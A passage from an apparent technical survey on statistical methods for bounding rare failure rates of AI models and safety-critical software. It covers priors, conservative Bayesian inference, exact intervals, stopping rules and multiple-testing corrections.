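The study does not test rare failures. Its typical success rates are near 50%, and squared error barely penalizes errors in very low rates. Predicting 0.1% when the true rate is 0.01% adds less than 0.000001 to the expected score. Ergun and colleagues also did not check whether their intervals contain the true rates at the stated frequency. Their processing would hide small rates anyway, because it adds half a success and half a failure to every public record. A record of 20 responses with no failures therefore enters the average as a failure rate of 2.4%.

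Using the same recipe for a rare failure would be dangerous. A prior weight of two is harmless when the expected failure rate m is near one half. But when m is 0.1%, the prior becomes Beta(0.002, 1.998), and 1,000 trials without a failure then give an upper bound of about 4 in 10^15.

### When an earlier model is a fair guide

The most natural source for a prior is the previous version of the same system. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020) studied this for safety-critical software, such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, who wrote it, regard the old system as a reasonable guide when the new one does the same job in the same environment and there are specific reasons to think it no worse, such as a fix for a known fault or an added safety check.

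Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires changes to railways to be at least as safe overall as what they replace. According to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody had worked out what such claims imply for the failure rate. The reasons behind these claims can also be wrong. A component that is more reliable by its own specification can make the whole system less reliable if the specification is mistaken. A change of environment can be just as damaging, as when engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding.

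By these standards, there is a good case for using a predecessor's record when the new AI model differs only by a patch or an extra output filter. The case is much weaker for a newly trained model with more tools and different users. Its developer would have to argue that the new model fails no more often than its predecessor under the old conditions, and that the new conditions are no harder.

When a tester considers the old record relevant but doesn't fully trust it, the simplest discount is to count each old trial as a fraction of a trial, which is called a power prior. Suppose the earlier model failed three times in 10,000 trials, the new one has passed all 1,000 of its trials, and the tester starts from a uniform prior. The upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 0.07% if each old trial counts fully, 0.09% if it counts for half, 0.18% if it counts for a tenth, and 0.30% if the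 tester ignores the old trials. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, also lets testers reuse earlier evidence when they can justify it.

The fraction is hard to justify because it doesn't correspond to any fact about the two models. It also treats the old record as a smaller sample from the same system, when the main worry is that the record may not apply to the new model at all. A mixture prior includes that possibility directly. The tester might give 90% probability to the old record being relevant and 10% to starting afresh with a uniform prior. But after 1,000 clean trials, the 10% shrinks to about 1 in 6,000. As in the comparison with "never fails", the clean run is strong evidence against the uniform prior, so it appears to confirm that the old record applies. To avoid this, the tester would have to put the 10% on failure rates that are worse than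 the old model's but low enough to make 1,000 clean trials plausible.

### Certain to be better, and still too optimistic

Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst case that doubt allows. They take the old system's failure rate as uncertain, with a known distribution, and add only the tester's confidence that the new system's rate is no higher. They then find the largest average failure rate for the new system compatible with these beliefs after a test with no failures, using a method explained in the next section. The table compares this worst case with the result of using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. The old distribution is Beta(1,1000), with a mean of about 0.1%, and the figures are the probability that the next trial fails.

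| Clean trials of the new system | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case, 99% sure it is no worse | Worst case, 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.054% | 0.067% |
| 10,000 | 0.009% | 0.016% | 0.026% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.014% |

Reusing the old distribution does little harm after 1,000 trials, but after 100,000 it understates the worst case by a factor of 4 at 99% confidence and a factor of 14 at 90%. At 90% confidence, no number of trials without a failure can bring the worst case below about 1 in 9,500.

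Reusing an old system's distribution can understate the new system's failure rate even when the new system is certain to be no worse. If the old system has a Beta(0.9,900) distribution, the worst case after 100,000 clean trials is still about three times the figure from reusing that distribution. This is because an improvement can lower the failure rate from one the test would have detected to one it can miss. For example, a new system that fails once in 50,000 trials is far more likely to pass than an old one that failed once in 100. Reusing the old distribution gives too little weight to such cases.

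These are worst cases, and a tester with detailed knowledge of the change could defend lower figures. Littlewood and colleagues see them mainly as a way to measure how optimistic another method is. They know of no case in which practitioners had quantified their confidence that a new system was no worse. A developer could estimate that confidence from its own release history, by counting how often a new model failed more than the last one under the same conditions. If all of ten past releases were no worse, a uniform prior gives 92% confidence that the next will be no worse either. Reaching 99% would take 98 such releases.

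## Bounds that hold for a whole set of priors

The worst cases that Littlewood and colleagues calculated for a replaced system come from conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor using this method states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000", instead of choosing a full prior. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the assessor reports the least favourable result that any of them gives. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an assessor with this belief can be at least about 96% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

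### Finding the worst prior

Let ε be the failure rate in the stated belief, θ the assessor's confidence that the true rate is at most ε, and t the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. In the example, ε is 1 in 10,000, θ is 90% and t is 1 in 1,000. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most t is

A/(A + B),

where A is the total prior weight of the rates up to t, each multiplied by its chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, and B is the same total for the rates above t. The worst prior makes A as small and B as large as the stated belief allows.

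The belief puts a share θ of the probability between 0 and ε. All of this share counts towards A, and it adds least if it sits at ε, the rate in that range with the lowest chance of a clean run. The remaining 1 − θ lies somewhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and t would add to A, so the worst prior puts all of it above t. It adds most to B just above t, where a clean run is most likely. The guaranteed confidence is therefore

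θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n].

For 1,000 trials, (1 − ε)^n is 0.905 and (1 − t)^n is 0.368. The formula gives 95.7% when θ is 90% and 71.1% when θ is 50%.

Using the worst prior doesn't require an assessor to believe that only two failure rates are possible. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor's actual beliefs are the constraints that define the set of priors, and that the worst prior in the set is a cautious reading of the evidence.

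The table shows how the result depends on θ.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in "at most 1 in 1,000" after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |
| 70% | 85.2% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 5,710 |

A frequentist 95% claim needs 2,995 clean trials, so the conservative method needs fewer only if the assessor starts with θ above about 56%. The conservative method also needs more trials than the frequentist one when the claimed limit is close to ε. With θ at 90%, this happens for any limit below about 1.33 in 10,000. For a limit below ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero however long the test is, because the assessor has given no reason to think the rate is lower than ε.

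### Miles without a fatal accident

The method's best-known use in AI concerns self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. A RAND study used frequentist statistics to calculate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, examined how much a developer's prior knowledge could reduce that distance. The requirement fell to 69 million miles if the developer was 90% confident, before any road test, that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, but rose to 476 million if the developer was only 10% confident.

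The conservative method requires a quarter of RAND's mileage because it accepts the assessor's stated 90% and is conservative only about what the assessor has not specified.

Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to tests with a few failures. Once a failure has occurred, the likelihood is zero at a failure rate of zero, so the worst-case prior can put the share θ at the lowest possible rate instead of at ε. The assessor therefore also has to state the lowest possible rate. Zhao and colleagues set it at one fatality in 10^15 miles, reasoning that a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

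The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The figures for tests with fatalities come from Zhao and colleagues. The claimed limits, in fatalities per billion miles, differ between columns.

| Prior | No fatalities, limit 10.9 | One fatality, limit 4.12 | 43 fatalities, limit 8.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 275 million | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys | 176 million | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
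| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

Zhao and colleagues also list lower "classical" figures for the last two columns, 243 million and 4.97 billion miles. These are the distances a car with a true rate of 4.12 or 8.72 must drive to show that it beats the human rate of 10.9, which is easier to show than the claims in the table. Supporting those claims with an exact frequentist bound would take about as many miles as with the uniform prior.

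A single fatality reverses the method's advantage. For the original claim of being as safe as a human driver, one fatality raises the total requirement from 69 million to about 1.56 billion miles. Under the uniform prior, the requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. Zhao and colleagues defend the high figures on public safety grounds, but much of the increase comes from the floor. After a fatality, the worst prior is one under which a car that meets its goal at all is so safe that a fatality was almost impossible. Raising the floor to one in 10^12 miles would cut the requirement in the one-fatality column from 3.88 billion to 2.2 billion miles.

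The same happens in the running example. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and certain that it is at least one in a million. One failure in 1,000 trials lowers the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 from 96% to 2.4%. Returning to 95% takes about 7,700 trials in total, or about 14,600 if the lower limit on the rate is one in a billion. With the uniform prior, it takes about 4,700 trials and no lower limit is required.

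### When the tested version changes

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a car that changes after its road test. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the developer is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% confidence about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The developer had a direct reason to expect the old version to meet its goal, but for the new version has only the comparison with the old one.

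Beyond some point, each additional clean mile by the old version increases the number of miles that the new one must drive. This happens because the worst prior includes a case in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. A very long clean record fits an almost perfect old version best, so it makes this case more probable relative to the others. A developer should treat this as a sign that "probably no worse" is too vague a belief, and try to say how much worse the new version could plausibly be.

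### Each claim has its own worst prior

The worst prior depends on the claim, so an assessor can't find it once and reuse it for other claims. The prior that gives the highest average failure rate, for example, puts the share 1 − θ at a rate that is fairly high but still leaves the system fairly likely to pass the test. After 100 clean trials in the running example, that rate is about 1%. Zhao and colleagues warn that borrowing a worst prior from another claim leads to optimistic errors. Here, the prior that is worst for the average rate would give 96% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, but the confidence guaranteed across the whole set of priors is 91%.

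Salako and Muhammad put many such problems in one form. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each. Let g(p) be the likelihood of the test result at rate p, and let f(p) be that likelihood multiplied by the chance of some future event, such as m uses without a failure. The posterior probability of the event is then

(prior average of f) / (prior average of g),

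and the task is to minimise this ratio over all priors with the stated interval probabilities.

The set contains infinitely many priors, but the search for the worst case only has to cover those with a single point in each interval, because for any prior in the set, one of these gives the same ratio. For clean runs, Salako and Muhammad show that all but one of the points belong at the ends of their intervals, and they give an equation for the remaining one. As the assessor states more and narrower intervals that match a particular full prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer for that prior.

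In the running example, 90% of the probability is on failure rates below 1 in 10,000 and 10% is on rates above it. After 1,000 clean trials, the worst prior that fits this belief puts the 10% at a rate of about 0.08%, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses is at most 12%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. For a million uses, however, the bound is close to 100%, because the stated belief allows a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

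Salako and Muhammad also measure how much a full prior adds to a partial one. Under the uniform prior, a customer who wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. The requirement rises to 46,861 if they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals of failure rates: below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Nine tenths of those demands are needed only because the calculation no longer assumes that the probability is spread evenly within each interval, an assumption that few people who use the uniform prior could defend.

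The method can also give a guaranteed probability of future success of zero. This happens if the assessor states only two intervals and the software fails once, however many demands it has handled correctly. The worst prior puts the lower interval's probability at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the upper interval's probability at a failure rate near 100%. Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to dismiss this result as too conservative, because it follows from how little the assessor has said. The logic is correct, but zero is a useless description of software that has failed once in a million demands. The assessor should add a defensible belief, such as a floor on the failure rate, before seeing the results.

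### Conservative claims that a system never fails

A stated belief that the system never fails helps with very large deployments, unlike a belief that its failure rate is small. Safety engineers call a system that never fails perfect. If an assessor is 90% sure that the system is perfect before a clean test, the chance of no failure in any number of future uses is at least 90%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, examined whether clean tests can raise that confidence.

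They also had in mind a protection system with a complex main channel and a very simple backup. If the main channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would not be safe, because a demand that makes one channel fail is often difficult for the other too. Multiplying the main channel's failure rate by the backup's probability of imperfection avoids this problem and requires only a weaker independence condition.

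In their set-up, the assessor gives a probability θ that the system is perfect and a probability x that its failure rate is at least y. The worst prior puts x at y and places the remaining 1 − x − θ immediately above zero, where a system is imperfect but passes almost any test. After n clean trials, the guaranteed probability of perfection is

θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)^n].

As n grows, this approaches θ/(1 − x) and never exceeds it. With θ at 50% and x at 5%, even an infinite clean record raises confidence in perfection to only 52.6%.

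Zhao and colleagues found this disappointing and looked for priors that a reasonable assessor would reject. They argued that nobody would give a positive probability to one exact non-zero failure rate, so the prior should be a smooth curve apart from the probability at zero. As an illustration, they limited the curve to beta distributions. The worst of these were U-shaped, so they then excluded those with a or b below 1. The table shows the effect for θ = 50% and y = 1 in 1,000, with x = 5% in the first two columns of results.

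| Clean trials | Any prior that fits the beliefs | Beta curves with a and b at least 1 | No rates between zero and 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 58.9% | 73.1% |
| 10,000 | 52.6% | 84.2% | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 52.6% | 97.8% | over 99.999% |

Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption in the last column as unreasonable because it rules out any imperfect system that fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The middle column comes from numerical searches, and they had not proved that it gives the true worst case for those beta curves.

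The middle column is also less conservative than it looks. A U shape needs both a and b below 1, so excluding every prior with a below 1 removes many that are not U-shaped. One of these is Beta(0.5, 1353), whose density falls steadily as the failure rate rises from zero, and which fits the same stated beliefs. Under this prior, the probability of perfection after 100,000 clean trials is 90%, not 97.8%. Values of a below 1 give more weight to systems that are imperfect but very reliable, which a test can't distinguish from perfect ones. By excluding these values, the assessor makes the kind of assumption about shape that the method was meant to avoid.

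### Sets of beta priors

Another approach keeps the convenient beta distributions but uses many at once. In Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, the assessor fixes the prior's strength, s, and lets its mean vary. (A Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes.) For a pass-or-fail test, the set contains every Beta(sm, s(1 − m)) prior with mean m between 0 and 1. After k failures in n trials, the posterior mean lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

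For 1,000 trials with no failures and s = 1, the posterior mean ranges from zero to 0.1%. The highest 95% upper bound in the set is 0.299%, which comes from the limit m = 1, the Beta(1,0) prior that Tasche matched to the exact frequentist bound. With s = 2, the value that most users choose, this bound rises to 0.47%. Reporting the whole range instead of only the worst case shows readers how much the result depends on the prior.

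The model gives less cautious bounds when the assessor also limits the prior mean. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, consider a system with four identical components, where one cause can disable several at once. The analyst expects at most 0.5% of failure events to involve all four. Of 36 recorded events, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved more. With s = 2, the upper estimate of the share involving all four falls to about 0.03%, a nineteenth of its starting value.

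Troffaes and colleagues conclude that this choice of s makes the estimates change too fast in response to zero counts. They let s range between two values and suggest setting the higher one by asking how many single-component failures it would take to halve your upper estimate for multiple failures. They answer ten, which gives an upper estimate of 0.11%.

Their question suits AI tests, but their answer of s = 10 does not. Suppose a tester thinks that the failure rate is at most 0.1% on average and uses s = 10. The most pessimistic prior in the set is then Beta(0.01, 9.99), which Xue and colleagues criticised. After 1,000 clean trials, its upper bound is only 0.0003%. A tester who would need 1,000 clean trials to halve the estimate should use s = 1,000. The set then includes Beta(1,999), which gives a bound of 0.15%. A set of priors protects the tester only if it contains a suitably pessimistic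 one, and limiting the set to beta distributions can exclude it.

### Where does the 90% come from?

The main objection to the conservative method is that θ is hard to justify and largely determines the result. In the running example, 1,000 clean trials multiply the odds that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 by a guaranteed factor of only 2.46, whatever θ is. An assessor who sets θ at 90% but can justify only 70% will report 96% confidence instead of 85%.

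Littlewood and Strigini, who later helped develop the method, had already raised this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They showed that a short test without failures can support a claim of extreme reliability only if the assessor already believes the claim. Someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, must more or less start with that belief. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that such beliefs need a scientific foundation and doubted that a good development process could supply one. A few earlier successes with the same process still leave doubt about the next system.

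Under a uniform prior on the process's success rate, reaching a θ of 90% requires eight earlier systems, all with failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that one system meets this bound at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer with years of deployment records might have that much evidence for all eight, but the systems also have to be similar enough to count as products of the same process. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

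The method's developers reply that evidence for θ can come from several sources. Zhao and colleagues point to safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, such as a monitor that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these with conventional methods, and the record of similarly verified systems gives a starting value for θ, which the assessor should lower if the data are doubtful. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) develops the argument from past systems for claims of perfection. It treats each new program as a random draw from all the programs that the same process could produce. Its model accounts for not knowing which earlier programs were perfect, since the record shows only which ones have run for a long time without failing.

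They also reply that a full prior needs all the justification θ needs and more, because it makes claims about every possible failure rate. This is a good argument against choosing a beta prior for convenience, but it does not make θ easier to establish, and the developers accept this. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues described supporting strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars as an unsolved problem, and Salako and Muhammad still say that partial priors will strongly influence any claim of extreme reliability.

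For AI systems, the argument from subsystems is strongest when a simple, separately tested control prevents the failure, such as a permission check that stops an agent from deleting files. It offers little support when safety depends on the model's trained behaviour. The assessor must also base θ on evidence other than the test, or the same failure-free trials will count twice.

An assessor who can't defend any particular θ can still report how high θ would have to be to support a claim. To claim with 95% confidence after 1,000 clean trials that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, an assessor must have been at least 89% sure beforehand that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000. The required prior confidence falls to 76% with 2,000 clean trials and 56% with 3,000. A regulator can compare these figures with their own confidence in the system and accept or reject the claim without adopting the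 developer's prior.

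## Intervals with a guaranteed error rate

An assessor who can't defend any prior belief about a system can still limit how often a test misleads them. The usual tool is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Whatever the true failure rate is, this interval contains it in at least 95% of repeated tests. After 1,000 trials without a failure, its one-sided upper bound is 0.299%, which the rule of three approximates. The guarantee applies to the testing procedure, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular system is safe. It also no longer holds if a developer repeats the test until the result is good and reports only that result.

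### How the exact bound works

To find the upper bound U after k failures in n trials, the tester looks for the failure rate at which so few failures would have been a 5% event:

P(at most k failures in n trials, if the rate is U) = 0.05.

When there are no failures, the upper bound U satisfies (1 − U)^n = 0.05. With 1,000 trials, the bounds after zero, one and five failures round to the same figures as under the uniform prior.

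The bound falls below the true rate only when the test produces so few failures that the chance of seeing that many or fewer was less than 5%. Counts that low therefore occur in less than 5% of tests, whatever the true rate is, and the argument doesn't use a prior.

The error rate is usually below 5% because failures come in whole numbers, so for most true failure rates no count has a cumulative probability of exactly 5%. Vasileva and Zuliani (2018), in *An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability*, compare intervals for the probability that a simulated system reaches a particular state. They note that many intervals have poor coverage when the probability is close to 0 or 1, but that the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below its stated level.

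The two-sided version allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper end after 1,000 trials with no failures to 0.37%. Kaur applies it to the Claude 2 result, in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, and gets a range of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. The textbook normal approximation would give 0.03% to 2.41%, and its upper end is too low.

### Coverage of Bayesian bounds near zero

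A Bayesian bound also has a frequentist error rate, which can be calculated. At low rates, coverage is weakest when the true rate is slightly above the bound that the prior gives after a clean run, meaning one with no failures. Every clean run then gives a bound that is too low, so the coverage is at most 1 minus the probability of a clean run. The table shows this for 1,000 trials.

| Method | Upper bound after a clean run | Coverage if the true rate is just above that bound |
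|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.2991% | 95.0% |
| Uniform prior | 0.2988% | 94.98% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.19% | 85.3% |
| Beta(1/3,1/3) prior | 0.15% | 77% |
| Log-uniform prior, floor of 1 in a billion | 0.04% | 35% |
| Beta(0.01,0.01) prior | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

The uniform prior misses the frequentist guarantee by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a tester who uses it can treat the guarantee as met in practice.

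If the true rate is just above the Jeffreys bound of about 1.92/n for a test with no failures, the chance of seeing no failures is e^(−1.92), or 14.7%, so coverage drops to about 85%. A longer test doesn't fix this, because the rate at which coverage drops falls along with the bound. As the true rate rises further, coverage recovers to 95% at 3.0/n and 98% just below 3.9/n, then falls to 90% because the bound after one failure is now also below the true rate.

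The Jeffreys prior still has 95% coverage when averaged over true rates drawn from the prior itself, and its upper bound is never too low for true rates below 1.92/n. It gives a lower upper bound than a method with guaranteed coverage, in exchange for coverage that is good at some rates and poor at others. Someone who believes the prior can reasonably accept this, but a regulator who has to answer for systems with failure rates around 0.2% has less reason to.

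### What small language-model evaluations show

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage for evaluations with few questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For all 80,000 evaluations, they calculated several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

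Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, also fell short of their stated level. The exact interval exceeded its stated level, so it was wider than necessary. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior and Wilson intervals both came close to the stated level. The Wilson interval is an improved normal approximation that does not shrink to zero width when every answer is right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two over the exact interval.

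The Bayesian method did well partly because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that average coverage matches the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates clustered around 50%, 83% and 17%, but kept the uniform prior in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals became too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. They also ran 3,000 simulated evaluations at each of three fixed success rates, 50%, 80% and 95%, with much the same outcome.

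None of these settings is close to 1,000 trials with no failures. The lowest fixed failure rate was 5% and the largest test had 100 questions. A test with both would typically have about five failures, and only 0.6% of such tests would have none. In the main simulation, on average one of the 100 sampled rates was a failure rate below 1%.

The ranking changes at lower rates. With a true failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 trials, the normal approximation contains the true rate only 63% of the time, because 37% of tests have no failures and give an interval of zero width. The 95% Wilson interval's coverage drops to 84% at a true rate just below 0.018%. Bowyer and colleagues' code for the Bayesian method returns an equal-tailed interval, which Kerman noted never contains the lowest true rates.

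The last two errors overstate the failure rate, so they are harmless in a safety claim. But they show that average coverage, which Bowyer and colleagues mostly measure, is a different goal from coverage at every rate. Average coverage is adequate for error bars on a leaderboard, where the scores are spread out and an occasional miss hurts nobody.

### When testers need the guarantee

An error guarantee that holds at every true failure rate is most valuable when the person choosing the prior benefits from a low bound. With a Beta(0.01,0.01) prior, ten trials without a failure are enough to report an upper bound of 0.035%, and a system with a true failure rate of 5% has a 60% chance of producing that result. The choice also matters with less extreme priors. If a regulator requires a bound below 0.2%, a system whose true rate is exactly 0.2% has a 13.5% chance of meeting the requirement with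 the Jeffreys prior and 1,000 trials. With the exact method, its chance never exceeds 5%.

Screening many models or categories creates a similar problem, even without bad intent. Suppose a team tests 20 categories of failure with 1,000 trials each, and the true rate is 0.3% in all of them. The chance that at least one category shows no failures is 64%. If the team then highlights the categories with no failures, their upper bounds of 0.299% will all be slightly too low. A Bayesian whose prior matched the real spread of failure rates would avoid this error, because the prior would already put most of its weight near 0.3%, but a default prior doesn't provide this protection.

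A regulator also has to consider how often a test rejects good systems. Requiring 1,000 trials without a failure rejects 95% of systems with a failure rate of 0.3%, but it also rejects 63% of systems with a rate of 0.1%. A longer test that allows some failures can reject fewer good systems. Accepting up to three failures in 2,583 trials still rejects 95% of systems with a rate of 0.3%, but it rejects only 26% of those with a rate of 0.1%. This requires about two and a half times as many trials.

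Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, prefer to allow no failures. They want to certify software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where letting a minor buy alcohol is a legal matter but stopping an adult is only a nuisance. After the test, they set the software's age threshold just above the highest estimate for any minor in the test set, so the software catches all of them. In a simulation with 600 minors, one outlier pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, and 29% of the adults then needed a manual check.

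The 95% guarantee holds for a single threshold chosen after the test. After a test on n independent minors, the chance that the software will miss more than a share p of future minors is exactly (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a clean run. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look more reliable than it is. This warning applies if the developer compares several algorithms on the same minors and submits the one with the most convenient threshold. Fixing the threshold beforehand avoids the issue, but Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that the certifier then needs a clear rule for what happens after a failed test.

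### Five versions and one clean run

The lack of such a rule can undo the guarantee. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%. It tests them one after another, with 1,000 fresh trials each, and stops when a version passes every trial. One version passes with probability 0.997^1000, or 4.96%. The chance that at least one of the five passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0496)^5 = 22.4%.

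In about 22% of such campaigns, the developer can therefore publish a run with no failures and an upper bound of 0.299%, although every version fails at least 0.3% of the time. With 14 versions, the chance would be just over one half. The error rate is below 5% for each test but not for the campaign as a whole.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error among the attempts. With five attempts, each gets 1% instead of 5%. Passing 1,000 clean trials then supports only an upper bound of 0.46% on a version's failure rate, and showing that the rate is below 0.3% takes 1,533 clean trials. The chance of any false claim in the campaign is at most 5%, even if similar versions give correlated results.

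Developers rarely know in advance how many versions they will test. They can still keep the total error rate at 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt and halving the allowance for each later one. To claim a failure rate below 0.3%, the first version then needs 1,228 clean trials and the fifth needs 2,151. Somebody outside the team has to be able to count the attempts, because otherwise the developer could report the fifth version as the first.

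For Bayesians, the fault in the campaign is that the developer reported one result and withheld four, not that it tried five versions. The failures of similar versions are evidence about the version that passed. Suppose the four rejected versions failed 12 times in 4,000 trials. A tester who considers all five versions equivalent would pool the results and, with a uniform prior, get an upper bound of 0.39%. A tester who thinks the last version is a real improvement would give the older results less weight, and would have to explain why. Both approaches require the developer to provide a full list of the tests it ran.

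### Bounds that hold whenever testing stops

A tester can also get a misleading result from a single system by deciding when to stop based on the results so far. Suppose a team wants an exact upper bound below 0.3%. It plans 1,000 trials, but extends the test to 1,580 if it sees one failure, and to 2,100 if it has seen two by then. The bound is just below 0.3% with no failures in 1,000 trials, one in 1,580, or two in 2,100. If the system's true rate is exactly 0.3%, the team has a 9.3% chance of reaching its target at one of these three points, rather than 5%. If it could keep extending the test forever, it would be certain to reach the target eventually.

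Switching to a uniform prior wouldn't help, because it would lead to practically the same bounds and claims. For a given prior, the posterior doesn't depend on when the team planned to stop, but the error rate over repeated tests does.

A tester can stop whenever they like without penalty if they commit to using only the trials before the first failure and report the exact bound for that clean run. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, the bound is wrong only if the system passes its first 998 trials, which has a 5% chance however long the tester planned to continue. Open-ended testing adds risk only when the tester continues after a failure in the hope that later passes will dilute it.

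For a bound that remains valid after failures, statisticians use e-values. For each candidate failure rate p, the tester calculates a ratio:

E(p) = (chance of the results, averaged over weights chosen in advance) / (chance of the results if the rate is p).

The weights are a distribution over failure rates, just like a prior. If p is the true rate, E(p) averages 1 at every point in the test. By Ville's inequality, the chance that E(p) ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester rules out every rate whose ratio has reached 20. With at least 95% probability, the remaining range contains the true rate at every possible stopping point.

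If all failure rates are weighted equally, the average chance of seeing n clean trials is 1/(n + 1), so the upper bound p after n clean trials solves (1 − p)^n = 1/(20(n + 1)). The table compares this bound with one whose weights favour low rates.

| Method, for 1,000 trials | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, length fixed in advance | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| Any stopping time, uniform weights | 0.99% | 1.24% |
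| Any stopping time, Beta(1,1000) weights | 0.37% | 0.62% |

Uniform weights fall mostly on implausibly high failure rates such as 50%, so the bound is more than three times the exact one. With well-chosen weights, flexibility raises the bound by about a quarter when no failures occur. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, an overoptimistic prior makes the bound too low, whereas a poor choice of weights here makes it too high but preserves the 5% error rate. A developer and a regulator who disagree about the prior could therefore both accept such a bound, provided they fix the weights before the first trial.

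### A guarantee is not a probability about this model

Ritmeester (2026) explains in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* that frequentist guarantees suit regulators because everyone can agree on them, whatever their prior beliefs. But he adds that following the procedure's recommendation is not necessarily rational in a particular case, because the right decision also depends on base rates.

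Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems to a regulator who approves any system that completes 1,000 trials without a failure. If 990 of the systems are bad, with a failure rate of 0.3%, and ten are good, with a rate of 0.01%, the regulator will approve about 49 bad systems and nine good ones. The guarantee holds because only 5% of the bad systems pass, but 84% of the approved systems are bad. If half of the submissions had been good, about 5% of the approved systems would be bad. The regulator's rule limits the share of bad systems that pass, but the share of approved systems that are bad also depends on the mix of submissions, which the regulator doesn't control.

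Ritmeester shows how someone who knows only the verdict should use it. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is good by the chance that a good system passes, divided by the chance that a bad one does. Here the factor is 90.5% divided by 4.96%, or about 18. If the odds start at 10 to 990, a pass raises the probability that the system is good from 1% to 16%. If good systems had a failure rate of 0.1% instead, fewer of them would pass and the factor would be only 7.4, so a 5% error rate alone doesn't determine how much a pass raises the odds.

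Kaur's decision rule accounts for the base rate through O, the prior odds that the system is unsafe. L is the loss from an unsafe release divided by the loss from a needless delay. Release is the better choice when the post-test odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. Those odds equal O times the likelihood ratio of the test result, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O).

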